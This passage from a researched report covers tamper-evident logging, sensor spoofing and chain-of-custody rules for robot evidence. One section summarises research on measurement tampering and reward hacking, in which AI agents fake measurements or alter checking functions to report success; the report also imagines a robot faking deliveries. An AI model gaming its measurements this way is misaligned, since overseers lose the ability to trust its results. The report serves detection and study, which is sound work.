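Certificate Transparency uses such logs for the certificates that identify websites. When someone submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include it. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later ask for proof of inclusion, and if the log can't supply it, the timestamp is evidence that the promise was broken. Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. Website owners have a reason to watch for certificates that someone else obtained in their name, but a robot's log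 might have no regular readers unless the insurer's contract requires audits.

### Saito's design for readings that get lost

A mobile sensor loses some readings even when no one tampers with it, and one lost reading breaks an ordinary hash chain. Saito therefore links each reading to the previous one and to the one *a* steps back. With *a* = 3, reading 503 contains the hashes of readings 502 and 500, so it can still be used to verify reading 500 if 501 and 502 are lost. In general, the links can bridge a run of *a* − 1 lost readings.

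Every *s*-th reading is a checkpoint. The sensor signs it, sends it to the operator's service, and at the same time sends its hash to a separate evidence service. The evidence service combines many hashes into a Merkle tree and writes only the root to Ethereum, a public blockchain, so one transaction fee covers the whole batch. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can rewrite it. A program on the blockchain stores the root with its block number, which shows the latest time at which the sensor could have created the readings.

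Such deposits would also have helped owners of the Canon and Nikon cameras prove that their pictures were taken before the key leak. Saito's earlier system for radio-frequency tags used deposits to keep records verifiable after a key leaked or a certificate expired.

Saito tested the links in a simulation of 10,000 readouts, in which each readout was lost at random with a probability between 0 and 50 percent. A readout counted as verifiable if an unbroken path of surviving readouts connected it to a checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints made more readouts verifiable but required more signatures. With a checkpoint every 100 readouts and *a* = 1, both links pointed to the same readout, so losing one readout made every readout between it and the previous checkpoint unverifiable. Larger values of *a* improved the results considerably, but the gains became small beyond about ten.

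The gains must level off because, between checkpoints, only the next readout and the one *a* steps later link to a given readout. If both are lost, the readout can't be verified, however large *a* is. At a loss rate of 50 percent, this happens to a quarter of readouts.

The published curves come from single runs, though Saito found the same trends in repeated trials. A larger limitation is that the simulated losses were independent, while real losses come in bursts, for example when a robot drives behind steel shelving. Saito recommends links of three to ten steps for bursts too, but did not simulate them. If a robot makes one reading a second and loses a minute of data, ten-step links can't span the 60 missing readings. The readings between the last checkpoint and the outage would then be unverifiable, and after a crash the insurer may want these most. The robot could reduce this risk by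 making an extra checkpoint whenever it registers a jolt, since Saito's design allows the interval to change during operation.

The method also works without a blockchain. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing a log's root in a newspaper, and the insurer could store the roots on its own server. A public blockchain is more useful if the operator and the insurer don't trust each other's records. In this design it stores only fingerprints, so it doesn't need the oracle that a blockchain program depends on for facts about events.

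### Logging systems for robots

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software in which separate programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. One program publishes to a topic, and others subscribe to it. For example, the crate robot's camera program might publish images to a topic that its obstacle detector subscribes to.

*Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) describes a recorder built for ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System. The recorder keeps a separate hash chain for each topic. From time to time, it publishes an entry's number and chain value as a checkpoint on a ledger that several approved parties maintain. The ledger receives only these checkpoints, so the robot's log can stay private. Both the robot and the recorder must sign each submission, so forging an additional checkpoint would require both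 keys. The recorder is meant to run in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The recorder or the owner can also declare a log final, after which the ledger accepts no more entries for it.

The recorder doesn't have to publish every checkpoint, because each one covers everything before it. With fewer published checkpoints, an overseer can still detect an alteration but can't locate it as precisely. White and colleagues chose hash chains over Crosby and Wallach's trees because adding an entry to a chain takes the same time however long the log is. Crosby and Wallach argue that chains lose this advantage once somebody audits them. Chains seem reasonable for a robot, because it has little computing power and an accident investigator will probably read its whole log anyway, but an insurer that regularly checks single entries from a large fleet would do better with trees.

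When two programs log different versions of the same message, a chain can't show which version is false. *ADLP* (Yoon and Shao, 2019) addresses this case with the example of a self-driving car whose camera program sends an image of a stop sign to the program that recognises signs. If the recognition program misses the sign, its supplier has a reason to log an image without one, or to log nothing.

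In this protocol, the camera program sends the image *D* with a signature over its sequence number and content, *s*ₓ = Sign(*sk*ₓ, *H*(*seq* ‖ *D*)). The receiving program must return a hash of what it received and its own signature. Both programs then log both signatures. The receiver can't log a different image, because it can't forge the camera program's signature for it. The camera program also has the receiver's signed receipt, which shows that the receiver got the image. If the receiver doesn't send receipts, the camera program stops sending it data.

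Yoon and Shao prove that the protocol exposes any false or missing entry as long as the two programs exchanging a message don't collude. If they do collude and neither logs the message, nothing shows that it existed. The protocol is therefore most useful to an overseer when different companies supply the programs, and much less useful when one manufacturer wrote all the software on the robot. It also assumes that the logging service is trustworthy, that each program's key stays secret, and that programs can't send invalid signatures.

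SealFS works at a lower level, as an addition to the Linux operating system. It lets programs append to log files but not overwrite them, and it authenticates the data with changing keys, much as Schneier and Kelsey's design does. González-Cantón, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) tested it on two commercial robots, the Summit XL and the TIAGo, in *Performance Impact of Strengthening the Accountability and Explainability System in Autonomous Robots*. They describe the setup as ROS 2, but their equipment list gives the version as Noetic, which is a ROS 1 release.

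| | Black Block Recorder | ADLP | SealFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test platform | Laptop processor, with network figures for a TurtleBot3 robot | Self-driving car at one-tenth scale | Summit XL and TIAGo robots |
| Processor load | Close to the standard recorder's until one processing thread is saturated | 88.7 percent in total, against 83.2 percent with plain logging | 0.6 percent |
| Added delay | – | About 6 milliseconds for a small message | On the Summit XL, mean time per write rose from 17.6 to 71.5 microseconds for audio and from 1.5 to 15.5 milliseconds for video |
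| Added data | About 110 kilobits a second of network traffic with one checkpoint per topic per second, or 400 with every checkpoint | 1.1 percent more log data | No detectable increase in file size |

The Black Block Recorder's network traffic of 110 kilobits a second is about 1 percent of the log data, which the TurtleBot3 wrote at about 1.4 megabytes a second on 20 topics. The shared ledger grew by less than a kilobyte a second. ADLP's delay comes mostly from signing, which took about 3 milliseconds on each side. Yoon and Shao suggest preparing the receipt in parallel so that the receiving program doesn't have to wait for it.

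In tests by González-Cantón and colleagues, SealFS added only microseconds when logging audio and navigation data, but each video write took about 14 milliseconds longer on the Summit XL and 10 on the TIAGo. Their conclusion that SealFS adds only microseconds and causes no significant problems in practice therefore doesn't fully apply to video. The robots still recorded video at nearly the same overall rate, so the delay probably matters only if a control program has to wait for the write to finish. On this evidence, slowdown is not a good reason for an operator to leave event logs unprotected, though full video needs testing on the actual robot.

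### False entries and cut-off tails

All of these logs preserve what the recorder wrote, including anything false. In the 2006 message, Kelsey warned that cryptographic logs work only if the machine is honest when it writes them. Later checks cannot repair a false entry, but a second party can make false entries harder to write. The sensor can sign its own readings before the robot's software receives them, and ADLP's receipts prevent a program from changing its record of a message that an honest program also logged.

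Cutting off the end of a log is easier than changing its middle, because no later entry refers to the missing part. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) credits Ma and Tsudik with naming this the truncation attack. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) explains that the attack can work on systems that store readable entries alongside their unencrypted tags. If the robot's log ends at 14:05, the operator could remove everything from 14:02 onward, and the remaining tags would still be valid.

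A system called Nitro merges a log's tags as the log grows, so the current tag always reflects the latest content, and it keeps changing the key. A shortened log no longer matches the current tag, and an attacker without the earlier keys can't make a new tag that matches it. Ending the log with a closing entry also exposes a cut, provided the recorder keeps working long enough to write that entry.

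Prompt deposit of chain values works even if the robot is destroyed. If the recorder sends its latest chain value to the insurer every ten seconds, the operator can't cut off anything older than the last value the insurer received. The final few seconds remain exposed, so the recorder should also send a value immediately after a jolt. Schneier and Kelsey describe the choice of interval as a trade-off between how often a machine is online and how often its owner expects someone to compromise it. An operator that may want to hide a particular accident can act at any time, which is a reason to keep the intervals short.

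### Different versions for different people

An operator could keep two logs, one with the jolt and one without, and show the first to its engineers and the second to the insurer. Both logs would be internally consistent and have valid signatures. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest Certificate Transparency log could also show different versions to different users, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party unless another mechanism prevents this.

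Outside witnesses are such a mechanism. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness stores the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. An honest witness that has signed the version with the jolt won't sign the one without it. Users can require signatures from several witnesses before they accept a root. If they require ten out of 15, any two groups of ten have at least five members in common, so the operator would have to corrupt at least five witnesses to get both versions accepted.

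This calculation means little unless the witnesses are independent. The article reports 15 deployed ArmoredWitness devices, small open-source machines kept by volunteers in different places, but a single team, TrustFabric, is behind the network. The checking software must also count confirmations correctly. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for verifying signed software. A user could require confirmation from several logs, but the library didn't check that the confirmations came from different logs, so one compromised log could satisfy the rule. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw.

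Public witness services are still at an early stage. TrustFabric's transparency.dev page offers test services and describes its production witness as in preparation, and IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page lists its production witness as under construction. An insurer could start with a simpler arrangement in which it, the robot's manufacturer and a workplace regulator each receive every root and compare them. They wouldn't need to read the robot's log and, like any witness, they wouldn't check whether its entries are true.

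### Recording that stops

If the operator switches the recorder off before the robot lifts crate 17, there is no entry to delete. Heartbeats make such gaps detectable. These are signed entries that the recorder writes at fixed intervals, say every ten seconds, even when nothing happens. With each one, it sends the chain value to an outside party such as the insurer. If the insurer receives nothing between 14:01 and 14:04, it knows that the recorder or its connection failed during those minutes, but not why. Poor wireless coverage in a warehouse would cause many gaps without any tampering. If the recorder stores its heartbeats and delivers them once the connection returns, the late entries will fill most of these gaps.

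*No Decision Without a Record* goes further with a design for software agents in which the component that approves actions doesn't return an approval until it has durably stored the corresponding entry. The crate robot could likewise wait to lift a crate until its recorder confirms that it has stored the order. This would prevent unrecorded lifts as long as the operator can't bypass the rule in the robot's control software. Applying the rule to every movement would be dangerous, because a robot about to hit a worker must be able to brake even if its recorder has failed.

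## False inputs to a working sensor, and cross-checks against them

Suppose the crate robot drops crate 17 in the aisle, and somebody puts 212 kilograms of sand on the scale in bay B. The strain gauge bends as it should, the converter outputs its usual 42,400, and the scale signs "212 kilograms" with a key that nobody has stolen. The log preserves the entry intact. Signatures, attestation and hash chains can't reveal this kind of spoofing, because nothing inside the device has gone wrong. Designs for signing sensors, such as SensorGuard-RV, usually exclude spoofing from their threat models. An overseer can detect it only by comparing the reading with other evidence.

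### Satellite positions

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position and the time from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. For most of satellite navigation's history, the civilian signals carried no proof of origin. A transmitter near a truck carrying crate 17 could imitate them, and the truck's tracker would then sign a false route. Jamming only blocks the signals, which leaves a visible gap in the record.

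Much of the evidence comes from aviation. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) relays an Aviation Week report that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The true number may be 50 times higher. RTÉ cites industry data on more than 430,000 incidents in 2024, but that figure includes jamming. In July, EASA (2026) revised its safety bulletin because the interference had become more severe and sophisticated. None of these figures measures how often people spoof their own receivers. Unlike an airline, which wants accurate positions for its aircraft, a truck operator in a dispute may prefer a false position.

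Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, now authenticates part of its signal. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) works roughly like this:

1. A satellite broadcasts a navigation message *m*, which includes its orbit and clock data, together with a tag, *T* = MAC(*k*ᵢ, *m*). No receiver knows the key *k*ᵢ yet.
2. About half a minute later, the satellite broadcasts *k*ᵢ, and the receiver uses it to check the tag.
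3. The receiver also hashes *k*ᵢ and confirms that the result is the previous key, *k*ᵢ₋₁. A digital signature authenticates the start of this chain of keys.

OSNMA releases each key only after receivers have stopped accepting new messages tagged with it, so that people who can check a tag can't use the key to forge one that receivers would accept. Once the key is public, anyone can make a valid tag, so a receiver needs its own approximate time to tell whether a message arrived before the release. For the same reason, a stored tag proves little months later unless a dated record shows that the receiver had it before the key was released.

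Galileo's OSNMA service became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have been required to have a tachograph (the device that records driving times) with OSNMA. One company has built the OSNMA check into a chip for small devices such as asset trackers. Many existing receivers need only new software to use OSNMA, according to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing*.

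The European GNSS Service Centre acknowledges that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. It authenticates the message's content but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. Genuine messages that arrive at the wrong time can therefore still produce a false position.

A second service, the Galileo Signal Authentication Service, is meant to close much of that gap by authenticating the ranging signal itself. The satellites encrypt one signal component, so a spoofer can't generate it in advance. The service publishes pieces of the encrypted sequence, locked with OSNMA keys that the satellites have not yet released. A receiver can record the signal, wait for the key, unlock the matching piece and look for it in the recording, so it never has to store a secret key. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service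 underway* (2025) reports that internal tests with encrypted signals began on 3 December 2025 and gives 2026 as the target for encrypting the signal on all satellites. Even a fully authenticated position only shows where the antenna was, so the overseer still needs evidence that the antenna was on the truck and that crate 17 was inside it.

### Lidar

Lidar times the echoes of its laser pulses, and another laser can overwrite those echoes. Most earlier tests of this attack took place indoors or at walking pace. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test, in which roadside equipment reached a car approaching at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. The equipment hid objects from the car's lidar in at least 96 percent of attempts until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance.

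They also tested a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving program. It crashed into a mock car that its lidar no longer detected, and in another run it stopped in front of a wall that didn't exist. A person drove the fast car, and the self-driving vehicle was much slower, at 15 km/h in the wall test. The road was straight and flat, the team knew the lidar's height, and the costly equipment could track only one lidar at a time. Commercial robotaxis may also have defences that the team couldn't test.

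Many robots also use lidar to locate themselves, by matching each scan to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that shifted ground vehicles' positions, as estimated by three popular localisation programs, by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical traffic lane. A follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), extended the attack to places with many distinctive features, including indoor spaces. With such an error, a warehouse robot could accurately report its estimated position and still name the wrong bay.

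Such results don't always lead to accidents. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against vehicles' sensors and stress that a false reading causes harm only if it survives the later stages of processing. For example, it remains difficult to make a modern lidar detect a false object less than five metres away, and a sudden stop usually requires one that close. This is less reassuring for an overseer than for passengers, because a false reading can corrupt the record without changing the vehicle's path. Most of these tests also assume an outsider attacking someone else's vehicle, whereas an operator decides where its own robot stands and what is in front of it.

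An operator could also blame a crash on spoofing that never happened. The raw scans could help settle such a dispute, since Sato and colleagues expect that software could easily recognise the random-looking points their removal attacks leave behind. A log that stores only the objects the robot detected would omit those points.

### Screens and sound

An image on a screen or a wall can pass for a real object in a camera's picture. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi and colleagues, 2020) tested how two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X's and the Mobileye 630, reacted to projected images and to images on a digital billboard. The systems treated fake road signs shown for a fraction of a second as real. The tests covered only the systems' live reactions, not whether an investigator could recognise the images in a recording afterwards.

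The same team built a detector that checks an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings. In their tests, it caught 99.4 percent of the false objects without a false alarm. Similar clues can reveal a photograph of a screen. The whole picture lies at one distance, which is the clue Sony's depth check uses. The screen's pixel grid can also interfere with the camera's grid and produce wavy lines. Compression can erase those lines, so an overseer should ask for the original file. Neither clue helps if somebody photographs a real, empty crate with the number 17 on it.

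Sound can make an accelerometer report motion while the device is standing still. The common type contains a tiny mass on springs, which vibrates when the sound has the right pitch. Trippel and colleagues, in *WALNUT* (2017), tested 20 models from five manufacturers. Sound produced false readings in 15, and the researchers could control the output of 13. With a five-dollar speaker, they made a Fitbit count steps that nobody had taken. The speaker had to be loud and close to the sensor, which is easier for the robot's owner to arrange than for a stranger. A false jolt recorded at 14:02 could shift the blame for damage that happened later on the truck. A microphone next to the accelerometer would at least record the sound.

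### Unpredictable tests

A spoofed input is harder to prepare if the overseer changes the scene unpredictably. The insurer could install a lamp in bay B that switches on and off in a secret random pattern, and later check that the camera's pictures show the same pattern. Old footage has only a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching *n* random on/off states, which is about one in a million for 20. Like the random number in remote attestation, the pattern shows that the footage is fresh, provided nobody can watch the lamp and alter the pictures quickly enough to match it.

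Some newer lidars contain a simple form of this check, called pulse fingerprinting. They vary the interval between two laser pulses and accept only echoes with the same interval. Manufacturers introduced it to stop lidars from interfering with each other. Sato and colleagues found a way around it on the devices they tested. They note that a longer pattern would be harder to imitate, but it would need more pulses, and the added laser power could harm people's eyes. Radio signals and lamps don't have this eye-safety limit.

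An inspector can test a whole instrument in a similar way. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) applies the idea to radiation detectors for arms control, where the inspected country may have had access to the equipment. Fuzz testing feeds a system many varied inputs to check that it responds correctly. The method detected representative tampering attempts, particularly with the stream of gamma-ray data. For the scale in bay B, the inspector could arrive unannounced with several known weights. This would reveal a changed calibration factor, but not sand that somebody had put on the plate the day before and then removed.

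Distance bounding tests whether a device is nearby. A reader in bay B sends a random bit by radio, and a tag on crate 17 must answer at once with a value that depends on the bit and a secret key. If the answer takes time *t* and the tag needs *t*ₚ to process the bit, the tag can't be farther away than

*d* = *c*(*t* − *t*ₚ) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. With *t* = 140 nanoseconds and *t*ₚ = 100, the limit is 6 metres. Relaying the signal from another building takes extra time, so a relay can only make the tag seem farther away. A cheat could guess the answer and send it early, but would have to guess correctly in every round, and with an even chance each time the odds after 20 rounds are again about one in a million.

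A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. *Ghost Peak* (Leu et al., 2022) describes an attack that made Apple's U1 ranging chips measure a distance of 12 metres as zero in up to 4 percent of attempts, using equipment that cost about $65. Even a perfect measurement locates only the tag. If the operator can take the tag off crate 17 and leave it in bay B, the reader will confirm that the tag is in bay B even when the crate is elsewhere.

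### Physical laws

Readings from different sensors can also be checked against each other. Suppose a robot reports moving a 212-kilogram crate from bay A to bay B. If the scale in bay A drops from 1,212 to 1,000 kilograms and the scale in bay B rises from 500 to 712, the total stays at 1,712, as expected. If the robot leaves the crate in the aisle, the total falls to 1,500. A mismatch like this shows that a reading or an assumption is wrong, but not which one. A matching total is weaker evidence, because someone could put 212 kilograms of sand on the bay B scale in place of the crate.

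The check works best if the instruments cover every way in and out. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) uses the same principle to look for false counts of people in a city, since everyone who enters a junction must leave it or still be there. But only 1.18 percent of the street directions in its network have a counter. False counts are easy to hide because foot traffic on unmeasured streets could account for almost any difference. Warehouse designers can get much better coverage by putting a scale or gate at every door.

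Most robots can check lidar against their own motion without extra equipment. The second study by Nagata and colleagues compares the position estimated from lidar with dead reckoning, an estimate of movement from the robot's inertial sensors. If the lidar position jumps four metres to the side while the inertial sensors register almost no sideways movement, one of them must be wrong. Nagata and colleagues report that their method accurately detected lidar spoofing, including their own new attack, and reduced the resulting position error. But small errors in dead reckoning add up, so the comparison is more reliable over seconds than over an hour.

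An alarm from any of these checks still needs an explanation. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026) is a set of test data for medical sensors, where an abnormal reading may mean that the patient is getting worse, that a sensor has slipped, or that somebody has injected a false value. Real recordings don't show which of these happened, because they don't contain the signal that the sensor would otherwise have produced. The benchmark therefore adds simulated attacks to real recordings, so the correct answer is known for about 200,000 short stretches of data. After an accident with crate 17, the overseer doesn't know the correct answer and has to look for other evidence.

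### Why independence matters

Separate sensors are the most general defence, but their value depends heavily on whether they can fail together. The following numbers are invented. Suppose each of three sensors has a probability *p* = 0.05 of being falsified, independently of the others. The probability that all three are false is

*p*³ = 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one case in 8,000. Now add a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password, that falsifies all three at once with probability *q* = 0.01. The probability becomes

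*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*³ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101

or about one case in 99. The shared cause makes a completely false record some 80 times more likely, although it is itself rarer than the falsification of any single sensor.

| Invented arrangement | Probability that all sensors are false |
|---|---|
| Three sensors, no shared cause | 0.000125 |
| Four sensors, no shared cause | 0.00000625 |
| Three sensors, shared cause of 0.01 | 0.0101 |
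| Four sensors, shared cause of 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| Three sensors, shared cause of 0.005 | 0.0051 |

A fourth sensor makes almost no difference to the risk while the shared cause remains, but halving the probability of that cause roughly halves the risk. An insurer with money for one improvement to bay B should therefore look first at what the existing sensors share. The scale and the camera may get their updates from the same supplier, send data over the same network and get the time from the same server. Buying them from different companies removes only the shared supplier.

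A common owner is the most serious link between the sensors. An operator that falsifies the scale's reading has the same reason to falsify the camera's, so if the scale's reading is false, the chance that the camera's is too may be much closer to 1 than to 0.05. The insurer can weaken this link by owning one of the sensors. A camera owned by the neighbouring business may be better still, because the neighbour has no stake in crate 17. Neither sensor is fully independent if it relies on the operator's power or network, though an outage would be visible.

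Sensors of the same type also share physical weaknesses. Sato and colleagues see no great technical difficulty in attacking several lidars with several sets of equipment, and point out that usually only one lidar covers each area. They consider using different types of sensor a possible defence but far from sufficient, since researchers have also fooled cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Still, someone who wants to fake both the appearance and the weight of crate 17 has to make the two readings agree, because sand of the right weight won't look like the crate and an empty crate with the right label won't weigh 212 kilograms.

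Software can also look for the source that disagrees with the rest. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) estimates how far to trust each of several agents that observe the same area. In one case study, the method detected two compromised agents that reported nonexistent objects. Agreement among agents would be much weaker evidence if a fault from one supplier affected most of them.

### Measurement tampering in AI training

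The same problem arises when developers train an AI system on tasks whose outcome they can't observe directly. They reward it for good measurements, so it may learn to produce those measurements without achieving the outcome. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the AI alignment research organisation ARC, uses the example of a diamond in a vault with several cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show. If it predicts that they will show the diamond in place, the question is whether that prediction is based on the diamond staying there or on someone tampering with the cameras.

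Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned this into an experiment. Each example consists of a text *x*, several yes-or-no measurements *m*₁, *m*₂, …, and the ground truth *y*, which the detector never sees during training. In a trusted set of easy examples, every measurement equals *y*. In a larger untrusted set, all the measurements may be positive although *y* is negative. Roger and colleagues call such a case a fake positive, and call it a real positive if the outcome did occur. They built four datasets:

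| Dataset | Ground truth | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there after a short program has run | The greatest shine and hardness in the vault, and its printed contents |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really earned its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank, an analysis of transactions |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition, which triggers changes to it | Positive emotions, predictions and film references in the changed text |
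| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Results of its test cases |

In one fake positive from the first dataset, an equally hard rock has replaced the diamond, and the program has altered the functions that report shine and contents. The measurements of hardness, shine and contents are all positive.

The most successful method uses failed tampering attempts, which leave measurements that contradict each other. If one camera shows the diamond and another shows an empty vault, somebody has probably tampered with one of them. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values, to distinguish trusted examples from those with contradictory measurements. They applied the probe to examples in which every measurement was positive, to test whether it could also detect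 successful tampering.

They tried three other approaches. Dirtiness probing looks for positive examples that seem unlike the trusted ones, assuming that fake positives will seem stranger than real ones. Probing after concept erasure removes information from the model's internal values about whether all measurements are positive, then trains a probe on what is left. Exclusion fine-tuning leaves the untrusted all-positive examples out of part of the training, so the model has less opportunity to learn that tampering also leads to good measurements.

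The score is the probability that a detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the diamond dataset, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. With a threshold meant to let 5 percent of fake positives through, the two best probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 percent.

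Results on the other datasets were worse. The probe for evidence of tampering was best on the stories and the text properties, but still performed well below a probe trained on the correct answers. On function correctness, no method clearly beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues suspect this is partly because failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the last two datasets. An incorrect program can pass some tests and fail others without any tampering, just as readings from a scale and a camera can conflict because one device is broken.

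The experiment used fixed examples, so no AI system was learning to avoid the detector. The programs and stories were also much simpler than real tasks. In a review below the forum post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a reader objects more broadly that developers can't construct robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. The problem seems less serious for moving a crate than for judging research. The reviewer also regretted that hardly anyone had used the datasets.

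### Detection since 2023

Later work on models' internal values has had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. Their detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to recognise the faulty rule on hard ones. On the same kind of scale as the 2023 scores, the best detector averaged 0.936 on a Mistral model but only 0.791 on a Llama model. That detector also had access to unlabelled test data, which makes the task easier than catching a problem the first time it occurs. No detector worked for all models and tasks, and EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging.

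When Johnston and colleagues used more names, most tasks became harder, which suggests that earlier detectors had partly been recognising the names rather than the faulty reasoning. Datasets that were difficult for one detector were usually difficult for the others, and two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.97. Combining three such detectors would be like combining three sensors that share a cause of failure.

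Other researchers look for tampering in the record of what an AI system did. This is part of the study of reward hacking, in which a system satisfies an evaluation without completing the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) found language models highly effective at judging whether programming agents had cheated. Hidden extra tests were less reliable, because a solution can pass them without being genuine. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known opportunities to cheat into text games, so a program can detect with certainty whether the agent used them.

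The broadest comparison, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026), combined eleven public datasets and had six language models, without special training, judge about 5,000 examples. The best model scored 0.962. The four stronger models that judged every source correctly judged 98 to 100 percent of cases in which an agent had directly changed the mechanism that calculated its reward, for example by making a checking function always report success. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2023, because the judges could read what the agent had done, and the tampering was often visible in its code.

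Those four models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in which agents used tools over many steps than on the rest, and they missed considerably more of the cheating. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in length, subject and labelling, so the number of steps may not be the cause. They tested mostly light, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

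A judge of this kind could read the crate robot's commands and detect that the robot switched off a camera before a delivery. It couldn't detect the sand unless the robot had put it there and recorded doing so. But a person can open bay B, and random inspections would provide the ground truth that the 2023 detectors lacked. If inspectors check 5 percent of deliveries and the robot fakes 50, the chance that all 50 go undetected is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. Inspections work well during training, when the robot repeats a task thousands of times and one discovery is enough to correct it, but they would miss a single faked delivery 95 percent of the time.

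## Chain-of-custody rules

An inspector who opens bay B to look for crate 17 may return with new evidence, such as photographs, a weight measurement and the robot's storage module, the removable memory that holds its logs and video. Custody rules cover the people, places and handovers involved, including which robot the module came out of, who had it overnight, and whether anyone was alone with it. Hashes can't establish these facts, though they can show that nobody has changed the files since the hashes were recorded.

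The main international guidance is ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), which the British standards body BSI lists as current but under review. The standard covers data that are already digital, not the conversion of analogue signals, so it does not apply to the strain gauge and converter under the scale. It also does not cover analysis. Two NIST publications add practical detail. The *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025) gives the views of a committee of practitioners, not official NIST policy. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022) deals specifically with digital files.

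### From the aisle to the laboratory

Identification means searching for anything that may hold relevant data, recognising it and documenting it. After crate 17 falls, the investigator records the serial numbers and locations of the robot's storage module, the scale, the camera and the operator's server, because custody rules can't protect a device that nobody has identified.

ISO/IEC 27037 distinguishes collection, which means removing the physical item, from acquisition, which means copying its data. An investigator might collect the module and leave the robot, or copy the module's data on the spot if the operator needs the module back. The custody record starts at collection. According to NIST, it should include at least what the item is, who collected and received it, when and where each movement took place, and why someone has custody of it.

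The collector puts the module in its own package, closes the package with strong tape, and adds a strip of fragile tape that tears if someone opens the flap. The collector signs and dates across both the strip and the package. Guttman and colleagues also recommend isolating devices that can connect to a network, because some can't be switched off completely and an outsider may still be able to change their data by radio.

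At acquisition, the examiner makes an image, a bit-for-bit copy that includes deleted data. If the hashes of the original and the image match, the copy is exact. Guttman and colleagues recommend hashing as close to collection as possible and keeping the hash where the examiner can't change it, on a separate computer system or on paper. An email will do if nobody with access to the evidence can alter the email record. Guttman and colleagues consider a blockchain too much work for most evidence units.

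Guttman and colleagues list four weaknesses that chain-of-custody rules have to address. Someone may change the evidence before it is first hashed, or change it later and replace the stored hash as well. With the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, someone may prepare two versions of a file that share a hash. Evidence and hashes can also change by accident. Hashing early leaves less time to change the evidence beforehand, and storing hashes separately from the evidence guards against someone replacing both. Guttman and colleagues still accept the older functions where necessary, but SHA-256 is safer when a party to the dispute created the files.

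Preservation keeps the data intact until somebody needs them. A robot's module probably uses solid-state memory, and Guttman and colleagues advise against relying on an unpowered solid-state drive for even a year. The evidence unit should therefore copy the data to a more durable medium, such as tape, and check the hash of the copy. Guttman and colleagues also recommend keeping surveillance video in both its proprietary format, which often contains much more data, and an open format, which is easier to play years later.

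If a file's hash no longer matches, a backup with the right hash can replace it. Block hashes, which cover parts of a file separately, limit how much of the file is in doubt. If an examiner divides a 64-gigabyte image into 1,000 blocks and one block fails, the other 999 still match. Without a backup, the examiner has to judge from the custody record and the security of the storage whether the change was deliberate.

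A transfer needs authorisation before anyone moves the module. The person releasing the module verifies the recipient's identity, and the recipient compares the package, seal and description with the paperwork and can refuse a package with serious faults. ISO/IEC 27037 has an annex on the minimum documentation for transfers. CEN's *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* (2024) sets out a standard digital form for similar information, including the holder, time, place and package details. This European specification covers evidence from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive incidents.

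Analysis is the least standardised step. NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022) notes that two examiners may find different subsets of the relevant information because there are often several ways to search for it. Examiners should therefore work on a copy and record the software version they used and what they searched for. If an examiner cuts a ten-second clip of the fall from an hour of video, the clip needs its own hash and a reference to the original. The committee similarly requires physical samples to have their own packaging, marking and chain of custody.

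### A record with a gap

The following invented record covers module SM-208 from the crate robot, after the accident at 14:02 on Monday.

| When | What happened and why | Who | Seal | Hash |
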